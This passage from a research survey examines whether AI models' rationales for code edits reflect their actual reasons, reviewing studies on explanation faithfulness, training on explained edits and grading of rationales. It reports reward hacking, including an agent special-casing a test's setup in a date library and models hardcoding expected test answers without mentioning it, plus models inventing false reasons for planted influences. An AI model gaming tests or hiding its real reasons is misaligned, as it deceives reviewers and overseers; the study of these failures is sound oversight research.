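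The method tests a reason only if the reason changes what the second model writes. One edit in the paper replaces a call to Size() with Length(). The human reviewer had asked for this because "Size" might suggest a number of bytes. Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of the edit. One gave no reason, one said that "Length" was more readable, and one claimed that the code would work more correctly across versions of Go. The last reason has no support in the diff or the reviewer's comment, but all three descriptions led to exactly the right code and got full marks.

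## Does the rationale report why the model made the edit?

Suppose two models repair `page_count` with edit A and attach the message "round up so that a partial last page is shown". The first chose the formula for that reason, while the second tried formulas until the visible test passed. A grader that compares messages with diffs would give both the same score, although only the first message gives the model's actual reason for the edit.

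The difference could show up in other edits. The first model has a reason to reject edit B, which adds an empty page at 20 items. The second would have kept edit B if it had tried that formula first, and it could have attached the same message to it.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reprints notes from an agent that did something similar while working on Carbon, a PHP date library. The agent noticed that the visible tests set the default factors for converting between units of time "and expect calendar math!", so it added a branch that checks whether anyone has changed those factors. The commit message "use calendar arithmetic unless the user has changed the conversion factors" would be true, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the agent took the rule from a test's setup.

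Running the code doesn't show why the model made the edit either. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task), cautions that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones doesn't prove reward hacking. A model that misunderstood rounding could also write edit B.

### Who writes the rationale, and when

| Writer | What it can know | What it can't know |
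|---|---|---|
| The model, before the edit | The request, the visible tests and what it has planned so far | Whether the code will follow the rationale |
| The same model, after the edit | The finished diff, and its earlier notes if it still has them | Most influences that its notes don't mention |
| Another model that sees only the diff | What the change does, and why people usually make such changes | How this particular edit came about |

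A rationale can help cause the edit only if the model writes it first, because a language model's earlier text is part of the input for its later text. A model that writes the rationale afterwards can give any reason that fits the finished code. An outside model that sees only the diff has to guess both the reason for the edit and the owner's purpose.

RETRACE, the system in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026), reconstructs the reasoning behind a repair from the record of the agent's work. The final patch is hidden, so RETRACE can't use the finished code to fill gaps in the reasoning. But it also requires the reconstructed reasoning to be logically consistent, so its account of a trial-and-error search could be tidier than the search was.

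Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models have any advantage in explaining themselves. They used questions about health, business and ethics rather than code. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with at most two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

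NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of errors that the explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% gives a score of 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations helped. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models.

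An outsider's guess therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining advantage is small but statistically reliable, and it appeared even in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning first. The experiment can't show whether explaining first is better, because the researchers randomized the order and pooled the results.

### Does the edit follow the plan?

One way to test a rationale written before the edit is to check whether the edit matches it. In *CoditT5*, Zhang, Panthaplackel and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to write an edit plan before the new code. The plan lists text to insert, delete or replace, but doesn't give the reason for the changes. For edit A, the plan would be to replace `total` with `(total + size - 1)`.

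On five sets of test problems, the code matched the plan in 74% to 92% of cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the plans guided the model's reasoning about edits. But the code could also match the plan because the model derived both from the same request, without using the plan to write the code.

CoditT5 could also write the right code from a faulty plan. In one example, a reviewer asked for unnecessary parentheses to be removed. The plan was to delete an opening and a closing parenthesis, but it didn't specify which ones, and the code had several. CoditT5 removed the right ones. In another example, the plan left out the first letter of a function name that was supposed to be deleted. Following it exactly would have left a stray letter and broken the program, but CoditT5 still wrote the correct code. The researchers say this happened often, but they give no rate.

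The researchers deliberately let CoditT5's code depart from the plan so that a mistake in the plan wouldn't have to spoil the code. This helps accuracy, but it makes the plan worse evidence of how the code came about. When the code departs from the plan, something missing from the plan must have determined it. A plan is good evidence only if a mistake in it would usually cause a mistake in the code.

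### Changing the plan

A stronger test is to change the plan and see whether the code changes with it. *Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026) did this with two programming tasks built on real Python packages. In one, a model had to repair a function that claims several items at once from a queue stored on disk. If any claim fails, the function must undo them all, and no other user may see the unfinished work.

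Each model received an explanation of the bug and a plan for the repair. Skarich put a plausible mistake in one or the other. For example, one faulty explanation said that marking each item as free again is as good as undoing the whole operation, and the matching plan told the model to do that. The table shows how often the resulting code failed:

| Task | Wrong explanation, right plan | Right explanation, wrong plan |
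|---|---|---|
| Claiming items from a queue | 59 of 270 (21.9%) | 145 of 265 (54.7%) |
| Finding shortest paths under restrictions | 101 of 189 (53.4%) | 156 of 188 (83.0%) |

After Skarich gave both columns the same mix of mistakes and models, the gaps were 32 and 29 percentage points. The type of failure also depended on the plan. Of 25 attempts with the plan to mark items as free again, 23 failed only the checks on whether other users could see unfinished work. None of the 24 attempts with a different wrong plan failed only those checks.

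The explanation mattered much less than the plan. When the plan was already wrong, a wrong explanation raised the failure rate by another 6.3 points in the first task and 2.2 in the second. The second increase could be due to chance. If rationales work the same way, the words about how to change the code affect the edit more than the words about why. An edit could then follow "round up" closely while the clause about the partial last page had little effect. This is an inference, because Skarich's explanations gave the cause of a bug, not what the owner wanted.

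Even with a wrong plan, 45% of the queue repairs and 17% of the path repairs succeeded, so newer models can also depart from a faulty plan, as CoditT5 did. Skarich wrote the plans and put them in the prompt, so the experiment shows that models tend to follow plans they receive but doesn't prove that their own plans drive their edits.

A model may also follow a plan that it considers wrong. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), five models mostly recognized an incorrect instruction as wrong when asked to judge it, but made more errors when they wrote code under it. If asked for its opinion of the instruction, such a model would give a sensible answer that didn't describe what determined its code.

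### Changing the cause

The opposite test changes something that may have influenced the edit and checks whether the rationale mentions it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives definitions that distinguish the two tests. Let P be the prompt, C the model's written reasoning and A its answer, which here is the edit.

- The reasoning is sufficient if H(A|C) is low, meaning that it leaves little doubt about the answer. "Round up" narrows the choice to a few formulas, while "fix the page count" doesn't.
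- It is complete if I(P;A|C) is close to 0, meaning that someone who has read the reasoning would learn little more about the answer from the prompt. It is incomplete if the test's expected 3 decided the formula and the reasoning never mentions the test.
- It is necessary if changing the reasoning would change the answer. It is unnecessary if the model would have written edit A whatever the reasoning said.

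Skarich's experiment concerns necessity, whereas Jia and colleagues studied completeness in code repair. They gave faulty programs and a few visible tests to Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and rewarded the models only for passing those tests. During training, the smaller model's pass rate on the visible tests rose to nearly 100%, while its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%.

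Many of its solutions stored the expected answers. For `page_count`, that would mean a line such as "if total is 25, return 3". After ordinary training, the model almost never mentioned this in its reasoning. In one example, the task was to find a small pattern in a larger grid. The model reasoned about empty inputs and invalid formats, as a programmer might when debugging, but its code returned stored answers for all eight visible tests, which the prompt had prohibited.

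Jia and colleagues then changed the training so that only the words of the reasoning directly shaped the model's updates, but left the reward unchanged. The models still cheated, but the stored answers appeared in their reasoning far more often, so a reader could have caught them. The researchers counted this as disclosure even if the model didn't say it was cheating.

A table of stored answers is also visible in the diff, so a reviewer could catch this kind of cheating without honest reasoning from the model. It would be harder to notice that a model had fitted an ordinary formula, such as edit B, to the only test it saw.

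Other studies have planted influences in tasks that don't involve code. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) added hints to reasoning problems. Jia and colleagues added hints to difficult science questions and counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into a model's reasoning. For example, they asked the model for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, inserted a reason to leave out Einstein, and then asked why he was missing.

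| Study | What the researchers planted | How often the model mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| *Unspoken Hints* | A leaked answer | 1% to 3% |
| *Unspoken Hints* | A hint that invites the model to agree with someone | 17% to 47% |
| *Unspoken Hints* | A correct equation | Over 80% |
| Jia and colleagues | A hint that changed the answer | 54% and 89% (two models) |
| Hao and colleagues | An extreme reason, such as hatred of humans | 1% to 18% (three models) |
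| Hao and colleagues | A plausible reason | 14% to 71% (three models) |

These rates vary too much to support a general estimate of how often models hide their reasons. The models mentioned influences that look like ordinary problem-solving, such as an equation, more often than ones that look like cheating. A failing test could look like either, since programmers are supposed to consult tests but not to pick a formula just because it passes the test.

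Hao and colleagues' result applies most directly to rationales written after the edit. The planted reasons clearly affected the answers, because without them the models had named the expected item more than 99% of the time. When asked why they had left it out, the models often gave a different, made-up reason, such as covering a wider range of scientific fields.

However, some of the rates may be too low. According to the paper's method section, the follow-up question came only after answers that left out the item, but the results section counts all 30,000 answers. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its answers after a plausible planted reason. If R1's reported disclosure rate of 35% includes those answers, and none of them mentioned the reason, then its rate among the answers that did change is about 63%. The same correction adds less than two percentage points to any model's rate for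 extreme reasons.

Mayne and colleagues raise a broader objection to evaluations that use hidden cues, and they count *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) among them. Such an evaluation works only if the cue influences the model, which happens less often with newer models. The objection is weaker for code, where a visible test is a normal part of the task. Even a model that ignores suspicious hints may fit its edit to that test.

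### When a true claim is enough

A reviewer might reply that it doesn't matter whether the rationale reports why the model made the edit, as long as it makes a true claim that they can test. For example, the claim that every item has a page and no page is empty distinguishes edit A from edit B whether the model reasoned carefully or guessed.

*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* gives a real example in which a false explanation was a sign of a bad repair. A function in Jackson, a Java library, returned a piece of text without checking that it existed. One repair tool wrongly identified returning the text as the mistake, and its patch was wrong even though it passed every available test. Another tool correctly identified the missing check as the mistake, and its patch was right. A reviewer could check both explanations against the code without knowing how either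 tool had worked.

The paper's own method, MetaReJ, tries to automate this by looking for contradictions. It makes altered copies of the faulty program, some with the same bug and some with a different one, and prompts the model for a way to fix each. It then prompts the model to judge whether each answer also applies to the original program. If the model is consistent, the result should be yes for copies with the same bug and no for the others. On average, 92% of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged were incorrect, but it missed 36% of the incorrect ones. It can't detect a mistake if all the model's answers are consistent with that mistake.

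The reply holds when the reviewer is deciding only whether to accept this edit, the claim covers what the owner wants, and the check goes beyond the cases the model has already seen. Rerunning the test on 25 items would add nothing. Some claims can't be tested this way. If the model writes in a rationale that it considered changing the database and rejected that as too slow, a reviewer can measure the speed but can't confirm that the model ever considered the change.

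The reply is weaker when people use a rationale to predict what the model will do next. In a moral dilemma that Mayne and colleagues describe, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. That matched its choice, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across models, about 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. A reviewer who checks less after finding 50 good rationales is making the same kind of prediction about code.

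Training a model to write true rationales is also not enough to improve how it chooses its edits. A model that fits formulas to visible tests could learn to describe each formula accurately afterwards, get a full score for the description, and keep choosing formulas the same way.

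## Do models write better edits when trained on explained ones?

Training on explained edits could improve the code a model writes. The model can read the explanation as part of the task, write it before the code, or learn to produce it because people want it. In each case, the training data also contain the edits themselves, and the model may improve from those alone. The useful comparison is therefore with a model trained on the same edits without the explanations.

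### Descriptions that the model reads

For *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected almost 58 million GitHub commits, each changing one file. They filtered these to create CommitPackFT, a set of roughly 700,000 commits that later studies have reused. They trained StarCoder, a code model with 16 billion parameters, on 5,000 of the filtered commits and about 8,600 chat dialogues. The commit messages served as instructions for the edits.

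The resulting model, OctoCoder, was much better than StarCoder at repairing code. The researchers had put a bug into each of 164 Python functions, and OctoCoder fixed them in 30.4% of attempts, compared with 8.7% for StarCoder. Training on the dialogues alone gave a significantly lower score, so the commits helped. But the main comparisons add or remove whole datasets, so they can't separate the effect of the commit messages from that of the edits. About a fifth of the commits were bug fixes, and the researchers think OctoCoder learned from the commits to make small, targeted changes, though it could have learned that from the code alone.

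Part of the gain may come from ability StarCoder already had. Its original training data included some commits, laid out as old code, message and new code. When the researchers presented the repair problems in that layout, StarCoder often beat OctoCoder without further training. They also trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on commits, and it repaired bugs about as well as a model of the same design trained on ordinary code.

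OctoPack found that a model needs training examples with answers in ordinary language to do well on a test of explaining code. StarCoder scored 0 on this test because it answered with more code. OctoPack's examples of this kind came from the chat dialogues, since the answers in the commit data were code.

In *SWE-Edit*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) present a system in which a main agent decides what to change and describes it in words, and a smaller model, the editor, writes the code. To train an editor, they took 3,500 examples from GitHub pull requests. GPT-4.1 wrote an instruction for each one after seeing the file before and after the change, the diff and the pull request's message.

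The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,800 of the examples using reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight edits for each instruction, and the reward depended on matching the code that the project had accepted, ignoring spacing and comments. On 500 other examples, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Edits in a usable format | 76.8% | 90.4% |
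| Edits that GPT-4.1 judged correct | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| Edits that matched the project's code | 32.0% | 38.8% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from better formatting. Assuming unusable edits were counted as incorrect, GPT-4.1 approved about 73% of the usable edits before training and 76% after. Better formatting alone would have raised the approved share of all edits from 56% to about 66%, which is four-fifths of the gain. The effect on complete tasks was small. With GPT-5 as the main agent, the system resolved 68.5% of 500 real GitHub issues with the untrained editor and 69.9% with the trained one.

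Zhang and colleagues don't report a version trained without instructions. Such a version would be hard to interpret, because the editor couldn't know which change to make. When text is the input, a better test would train two editors on the same descriptions of the changes and give only one of them the reasons. One editor could learn from "replace floor division with ceiling division in page_count", and the other from the same sentence followed by "so that a partial last page is shown". Under SWE-Edit's guidance, the main agent should name the function and say exactly what to change, so its instructions can work without giving a reason for the change.

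### Edit steps without explanations

Some of the benefit of training on edits doesn't come from explanations. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, turned finished programs into sequences of small edits with no explanations. Their algorithm, LintSeq, deletes a random line from a program, runs a linter (a tool that scans code for errors), and deletes any other lines that no longer work. It repeats this until nothing is left, then reverses the order so that each deletion becomes an addition.

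Suppose a program imports a maths library and has a version of `page_count` that uses it. If LintSeq deletes the function's only instruction, it must also delete the function's header, since a header with nothing under it is an error. The import line can stay until the next round. Reversing the deletions turns the program into two edits, one that adds the import and one that adds the function.

The researchers started with about 88,900 programs, each paired with an instruction describing the whole program, and removed any explanations from the answers. They trained each of six models (150 million to 14 billion parameters) once on the complete programs and once on the edit sequences, for the same number of steps. Across the four larger models, training on edit sequences raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by an average of 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points on four benchmarks,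 though not every model improved on every benchmark.

How the algorithm divided the programs also mattered. When the researchers deleted lines at random without the linter, their two smallest models scored lower on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. The smallest model's score fell from 6.4% to 4.5%, and the other's fell from 8.4% to 6.0%.

LintSeq orders its edits randomly, so the individual edits have no purpose. If someone compared a model trained on explained edit steps with one trained on whole programs, the first might score a few points higher because of the edit steps alone, even if the explanations were useless. The size of that advantage for real edits is unknown. LintSeq produces only additions, so it could not produce edit A or edit B, which both replace a line.

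### Specifications and rules written before the edit

In *EDITLORD*, Li, Jan and colleagues (2025) test this question more directly by training models on the same edits with and without accompanying text. The model trained with text writes a functional specification and editing rules before the new code. The specification describes what the program does and what inputs and outputs it should have. The rules describe how to change it, for example by removing an unnecessary sort or replacing a slow way of reading input with a faster one.

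GPT-4o mini wrote this text after seeing both versions of each training program. It first wrote rules for every pair, then repeatedly merged similar rules and threw out any that were too general to be useful ("check for potential vulnerability") or too specific to reuse. If x is the old code, s the specification, R the rules and y the new code, the trained model learns:

P(y, s, R | x) = P(s | x) × P(R | x, s) × P(y | x, s, R)

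Only the last term could improve the edit, because the model now generates the code conditioned on the specification and rules it has already written. CoditT5 also wrote a plan first, but its plan listed changes to the text of the code, whereas these rules are in ordinary language.

Li and colleagues tested three tasks: making programs faster, removing security flaws, and making decompiled code (code that a tool has reconstructed from a compiled program) readable. The table gives results for DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters. The figures are for a single attempt, except those for decompilation.

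| What the model learned to write | Speed task: correct and at least 10% faster | Speed task: correct | Decompilation: correct | Security: correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code only | 12.5% | 18.5% | 38.9% | 5.3% |
| Specification, then code | 12.5% | 21.4% | 38.9% | 6.0% |
| Rules, then code | 15.7% | 26.2% | 29.8% | 6.7% |
| Specification, rules, then code | 16.4% | 28.9% | 46.6% | 7.4% |

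Using both kinds of text together gave the best result in every column. The clearest gain is in correctness on the speed task, which has 978 test programs. The decompilation task has only 131, so the rise from 38.9% to 46.6% amounts to ten programs and could be due to chance. The fall to 29.8% with rules alone could also be due to chance, though it suggests that a model can follow a plausible rule and still break the program.

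Results were mixed for larger models. With 6.7 billion parameters, a model trained with the full method got only three more decompiled programs right than one trained the ordinary way. It also did worse on one measure of the security task, producing working code within ten attempts 41.3% of the time, compared with 45.5% for ordinary training.

The text can help even when a more capable model didn't write it. GPT-4o mini got 88 of the 131 decompiled programs right after the researchers trained it on text it had written itself, compared with 69 after training on code alone. But it had seen the correct edits when it wrote the text, so the text could still contain hints that it couldn't have worked out from the old code.

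In another test, two of the researchers corrected the specifications and rules before the 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote its code. On the speed task, this raised the share of correct programs from 28.9% to 53.0%. The model was evidently using the text, and mistakes in the text it generated made some of its edits incorrect. Some of the gain may come from the researchers' knowledge, since they could study each test program and add rules.

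This is the best evidence that writing text first can improve edits to ordinary code, but little of that text explains the purpose of the edit. The task already sets the purpose, such as making the program faster. The method also assumes that the new code should behave like the old code, so the specification describes what the two versions have in common. That assumption doesn't hold for repairing `page_count`, because the repaired code must return a different number for 25 items.

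A better edit also doesn't show that the rationale before it is true. Suppose every rounding repair in the training data came with the words "because sellers complained". A model could learn to write those words before a rounding repair on a website that has no sellers. The explanation would be false, but it might still help the model recall the right formula.

### Explanations as part of the answer

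The most direct test of explanations as training targets uses mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Repairing a faulty Lean proof is therefore a kind of code edit. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,000 faulty proofs from about 39,500 correct ones, for example by replacing a theorem that the proof relied on with a similar one. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short explanation of each error and a one-sentence suggestion for fixing it.

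The researchers trained three models to repair the proofs, with and without explanations. The models that learned to explain wrote the explanation and the suggestion first, then the corrected proof. A repair succeeded if Lean accepted the proof at the first attempt:

| Model | Before this training | Trained on repairs alone | Trained on explanations and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 31.2% | 27.4% |
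| Goedel-8B | 15.5% | 36.7% | 34.6% |
| Kimina-8B | 11.1% | 36.9% | 31.9% |

All three models repaired fewer proofs when they also had to explain their repairs. The researchers trained separate versions of the two larger models on each of four types of error. In those eight comparisons, explanations lowered the score seven times and left it unchanged once. The individual gaps are uncertain, however. The 1,835 faulty proofs in the test came from only 200 theorems, so they are less informative than 1,835 unrelated problems would be, and Goedel's two-point gap could easily be chance.

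There are at least two possible reasons for the loss. First, the explanations may have taken up some of the training that would otherwise have gone into repairs. The researchers kept the version of each model with the lowest error on its whole answer, which may not have been the version that was best at proofs. Second, the models may have written wrong explanations and then followed them. Putting the explanation after the proof would help distinguish these reasons, because an explanation can't affect a repair the model has already written.

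Wang and colleagues consider the loss acceptable in exchange for answers that people can understand. They also found that the explanations helped another model, DeepSeek, which repaired 29% of the proofs with explanations from the trained Qwen but only 4% with explanations from the untrained one. This shows that the explanations were useful, but not that the trained Qwen used them in writing its own proofs, because an explanation that names the right theorem already provides much of the repair.

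The result may not apply to rationales for ordinary edits. In Lean, the theorem specifies exactly what the proof must establish, and the computer checks all of it. There is no unstated choice like the one between showing every item and leaving room for a new one, so a statement of purpose adds no information. EDITLORD's gains also show that text doesn't always make edits worse. The two studies differ in the kind of text, the task and the models, and nobody has worked out which difference matters.

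### Where the explanations come from

Commit messages written by people are plentiful but often poor, so researchers filter them. For OctoPack, Muennighoff and colleagues removed messages such as "update", "dummy" and "no message". To build CommitPackFT, they then kept only messages that looked like instructions. Each had to have more than four words and begin with a verb from a fixed list. They used only the subject line and dropped any message with a web link, a hashtag or an issue number. About 1.2% of the commits were left.

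These rules remove a lot of junk, but probably remove reasons too. The remaining subject lines average about seven words, which leaves little room for a reason, while the longer message body has more. An issue number is no use to a model that can't open the issue, but Sun and colleagues found that the issue report often explains why a change is needed. The filter would reject "Round up so that a partial last page is shown", which gives a reason, because "round" isn't on its list of verbs, but it would accept "Add one to the page count", which gives none.

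Even training on filtered commit messages may not help much. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025) reports only "limited improvements" in editing from training on CommitPackFT with the messages as instructions. In its own method, a language model writes the old code, the new code and an explanation of the edit, then uses the explanation to write instructions in four styles, from detailed to conversational. The explanation is used to write the prompt, so here too the text is an input rather than a training target.

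Text written by a model is tidier, but any mistakes in it enter the training data. Suppose GPT-4.1 had described edit B as "round up" when it wrote the instructions for SWE-Edit. Training would reward the editor for adding an empty page when someone asks it to round up. One such example among 2,800 would hardly matter, but the editor could learn a mistake that the model writing the instructions makes often.

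Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the instructions and to judge the edits, so the judgments may repeat misreadings in the instructions, and a test based on the same data can miss them. The reward also works poorly for correct edits whose code differs from the project's. GPT-5 matched the project's code in only 44.1% of the test examples, although GPT-4.1 judged 77.2% of its edits correct. Resolving real issues is a better check because the researchers ran tests on the finished code for that task.

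### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained models on the same ordinary code edits with and without a statement of their purpose. Such an experiment would have to give every model the old code and the owner's request, both in training and in testing. Otherwise, the model that writes rationales would have to guess the purpose, and the experiment would measure how well it guesses. The models would then differ only in what they learn to write:

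| Training output | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The edit alone | How much the model learns from the edits themselves |
| A summary of the change, then the edit | Whether describing the change first helps |
| The summary and the true purpose, then the edit | Whether the purpose adds anything to the summary |
| The summary and a purpose taken from another edit, then the edit | Whether the purpose has to be the right one or any extra words will do |
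| The edit, then the summary and the true purpose | Whether the text has to come first |

The test problems would need requests that call for different code in similar situations. For `page_count`, one request might ask for every item to appear and another for room to add a new one, with tests on both 20 and 25 items. If about 30% of edits succeed and including the purpose adds three percentage points, reliably detecting the gain would take roughly 3,700 problems per model, or fewer if all the models attempted the same ones. People would have to compare the rationales with the requests separately.

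## Does grading the rationale cover the purpose that the diff leaves ungraded?

Grading the rationale can cover the purpose if the grader also knows it from another source. If a model attaches "round up so that a partial last page is shown" to an edit, the grader learns what the edit is supposed to do, but not whether the owner asked for that or whether the code does it. To check both, the grader needs the owner's request and a way to run the program.

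### Three comparisons

With the request, the diff and a running program, a grader can check a rationale in three ways:

- The diff check compares the rationale with the diff, to see whether it describes the changed lines truly and leaves out nothing important.
- The request check compares the rationale with the original request, to see whether it states the purpose the owner had in mind.
- The behaviour check turns the rationale into tests and runs the program on them, to see whether the code does what the rationale promises.

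Suppose a website's owner wrote, "Customers can't see the last few items. Show every item, but don't add empty pages." If the grader skips even one of the checks, a model can get full marks for a poor rationale.

Without the request check, the model can restate the changed lines. "Replace total // size with total // size + 1" describes edit B exactly and matches what the program does, but it doesn't give the edit's purpose. Without the diff check, the model can copy the request. The copy fits the request perfectly and, if the edit works, also matches what the program does, but it doesn't tell a reader what changed. Without the behaviour check, the model can describe behaviour the code doesn't have. "Round up so that a partial last page is shown" fits the request and looks like a fair description of edit B, but edit B always adds one instead of rounding up.

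The request check and the behaviour check work as a chain. Let Q be the set of behaviours that the request allows, R the set that the rationale allows, and b what the program actually does. Then:

if R ⊆ Q and b ∈ R, then b ∈ Q

If the rationale is at least as strict as the request, and the program satisfies the rationale, then the program satisfies the request. Testing can show this only for the inputs tried.

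The chain breaks when the rationale is looser than the request. "Show every item" allows empty pages, and edit B does show every item. A grader who only checks that the rationale's words appear in the request will pass this rationale. The grader also has to check whether the rationale has dropped any of the request's limits. A rationale that copies the request drops none, but then R and Q are the same set, so the behaviour check only tests the code against the request and the rationale adds nothing.

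### Scoring four versions of the repair

Here is how the three checks would treat four combinations of edit and rationale for `page_count`:

| Edit and rationale | Diff check | Request check | Behaviour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A, "round up so that a partial last page is shown" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Edit B, with the same text | Fail, though only a careful reader would notice | Pass | Fail: 20 items give 3 pages, not 2 |
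| Edit A, "speed up page counting" | Fail: nothing in the new line makes it faster | Fail: the owner didn't ask for speed | Fail: a timing test should find no gain |
| Edit B, "add one to the quotient" | Pass | Fail: it states no purpose | Pass |

In the test on 20 items, the tester has to get the expected result of 2 pages from the words "round up", not from edit B's code.

If the reward is the number of checks passed, edit A with the wrong reason gets 0 out of 3, while edit B with a bare description gets 2. Those scores are sensible for the two texts, but using them as the whole reward would train a model to produce faulty edits with accurate descriptions rather than correct edits with wrong reasons. Multiplying the scores avoids this, because only edit A with the true purpose gets a nonzero score. However, reinforcement learning often works by comparing several attempts at one problem,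 and if none of them passes all three checks, they all score 0 and the comparison provides no training signal.

It may be better to score the code and the text separately. In its work on confessions (2025), OpenAI rewards a model for the honesty of a separate self-report. For edit B, an honest report might read, "This adds an empty page when the last page is full, and I tried it only on 25 items." With a single combined reward, this admission gives the grader a reason to mark down the edit, so the model does better by leaving it out. If the score for the report can't lower the score for the code, the admission carries no penalty. But such a self-report is mainly about the model's own conduct, so it could be completely honest and still leave out why the owner wanted the change.

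### Changes that the rationale doesn't mention

Tests derived from a rationale cover only what the rationale promises. Suppose `page_count` began with a check that rejects a page size of zero or less, and edit C makes the same repair as edit A but also drops the check:

```
 def page_count(total, size):
-    if size <= 0:
-        raise ValueError("size must be positive")
-    return total // size
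+    return (total + size - 1) // size
```

The rationale is still "round up so that a partial last page is shown". It is true, it fits the request, and edit C passes the tests on 20, 21 and 25 items. The diff shows that the check is missing, but language models overlooked about a third of the omissions in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

To find omissions by running the code, a grader has to start from the program instead of the text. It can run the old and new versions on many inputs and look for a difference that the rationale doesn't explain:

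| Items | Page size | Old code | Edit C | Does the rationale explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 | There is none |
| 25 | −10 | Error | −2 | No |

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) automates this method for pull requests. Its tool, Testora, uses a language model to write up to 40 short programs that use the changed functions, half with ordinary inputs and half with unusual ones. It runs each program on the code before and after the change. When the results differ, a model given the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion classifies the difference as intended or unintended by the developer.

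According to its description, one pull request to SciPy, a scientific library for Python, added support for different kinds of arrays to a function that measures entropy. The description didn't imply that results would change, but the function's output for the same 14 numbers went from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The developers merged the pull request without noticing the difference.

Pradel ran Testora on hundreds of pull requests from four Python projects and found 30 with a change in behaviour that didn't match the stated intention. Nineteen of the 30 introduced bugs. He reported the 13 that were still present, and the developers confirmed ten. The other 11 pull requests fixed a bug that their authors hadn't mentioned and probably hadn't known about. An omission is therefore a fault in the rationale but not always in the edit, which is another reason to score the two separately.

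As a grader, Testora would make many mistakes. Pradel tested it on 164 differences he had labelled by hand, 25 of them as unintended. With his default model, the small GPT-4o-mini, it had 60% recall and 58% precision, so it caught about 15 of the 25 and raised about 11 false alarms. With GPT-4o, it raised fewer false alarms but caught only 40% of the unintended differences. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

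Testora would probably catch edit B, because the page count for 20 items changes from 2 to 3 and the rationale doesn't explain it. It might well miss edit C. To avoid trivial reports, it ignores differences caused by illegal inputs, such as a page size of −10. It also discards any test that makes both versions fail, as a page size of 0 would. These rules make sense for finding bugs that users will run into, but they hide the loss of a check that only rejects bad input.

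The tool also uses the developer's text as the standard for what was intended. If the rationale for edit B were "leave room for a new item", the tool would count the third page for 20 items as intended, even though the owner had asked for no empty pages, and only the request check could catch the error.

### A patch as the answer to a bug report

Quatrain, an early system described in *Is this Change the Answer to that Problem?* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the one that counted missing reasons in commit messages), relied entirely on a form of the request check. It treated a bug report as a question and the description of a patch as a proposed answer. It turned both texts into lists of numbers, used a small neural network to relate the words of one to the words of the other, and predicted from their similarity whether the patch was correct, without using the code.

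The dataset contained 9,135 patches for 1,301 bugs, and 1,591 of the patches were correct. Developers' patches had commit messages, while the CodeTrans model wrote descriptions of repair tools' patches from the code changes. Quatrain's ROC-AUC for ranking correct patches above incorrect ones was 0.886. With a lenient threshold, it accepted 92.7% of the correct patches and rejected 61.7% of the incorrect ones.

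Two further experiments make this less impressive. When the researchers replaced the developers' messages with CodeTrans descriptions of the same patches, the share that Quatrain accepted fell from 82% to 45%. When they kept the developers' messages but swapped each bug report for a random one, Quatrain still accepted 78% of the patches it had accepted before. Tian and colleagues emphasize the other 22%, as a sign that Quatrain does relate the description to the report. But a grader that checks whether the description fits the report should reject nearly all patches paired with a random report.

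Quatrain may have learned to recognize human writing. The correct patches seem to include all 1,301 written by developers, while the incorrect ones came from repair tools. Consider a rule that accepts a patch if a person wrote its message and rejects it otherwise. It would rank every developer's patch above every incorrect one, and the 290 correct patches from tools would tie with the incorrect ones, which counts as half:

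1,301/1,591 + ½ × 290/1,591 ≈ 0.91

This rule would beat Quatrain without using the bug reports. The training examples did include developers' messages paired with the wrong reports, which should have discouraged the shortcut, but the result with random reports suggests that the model still relied on it to some extent. When CodeTrans wrote every description, so that style was no longer a clue, the AUC was 0.774. An older classifier that used only the code reached 0.746 on the same patches.

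A description written from the diff alone can't add information about the purpose, so it could give Quatrain little more than a convenient summary. A model rewarded by a grader like Quatrain could raise its score by writing more like a developer, regardless of what its edits did.

### Grading the edit against the request directly

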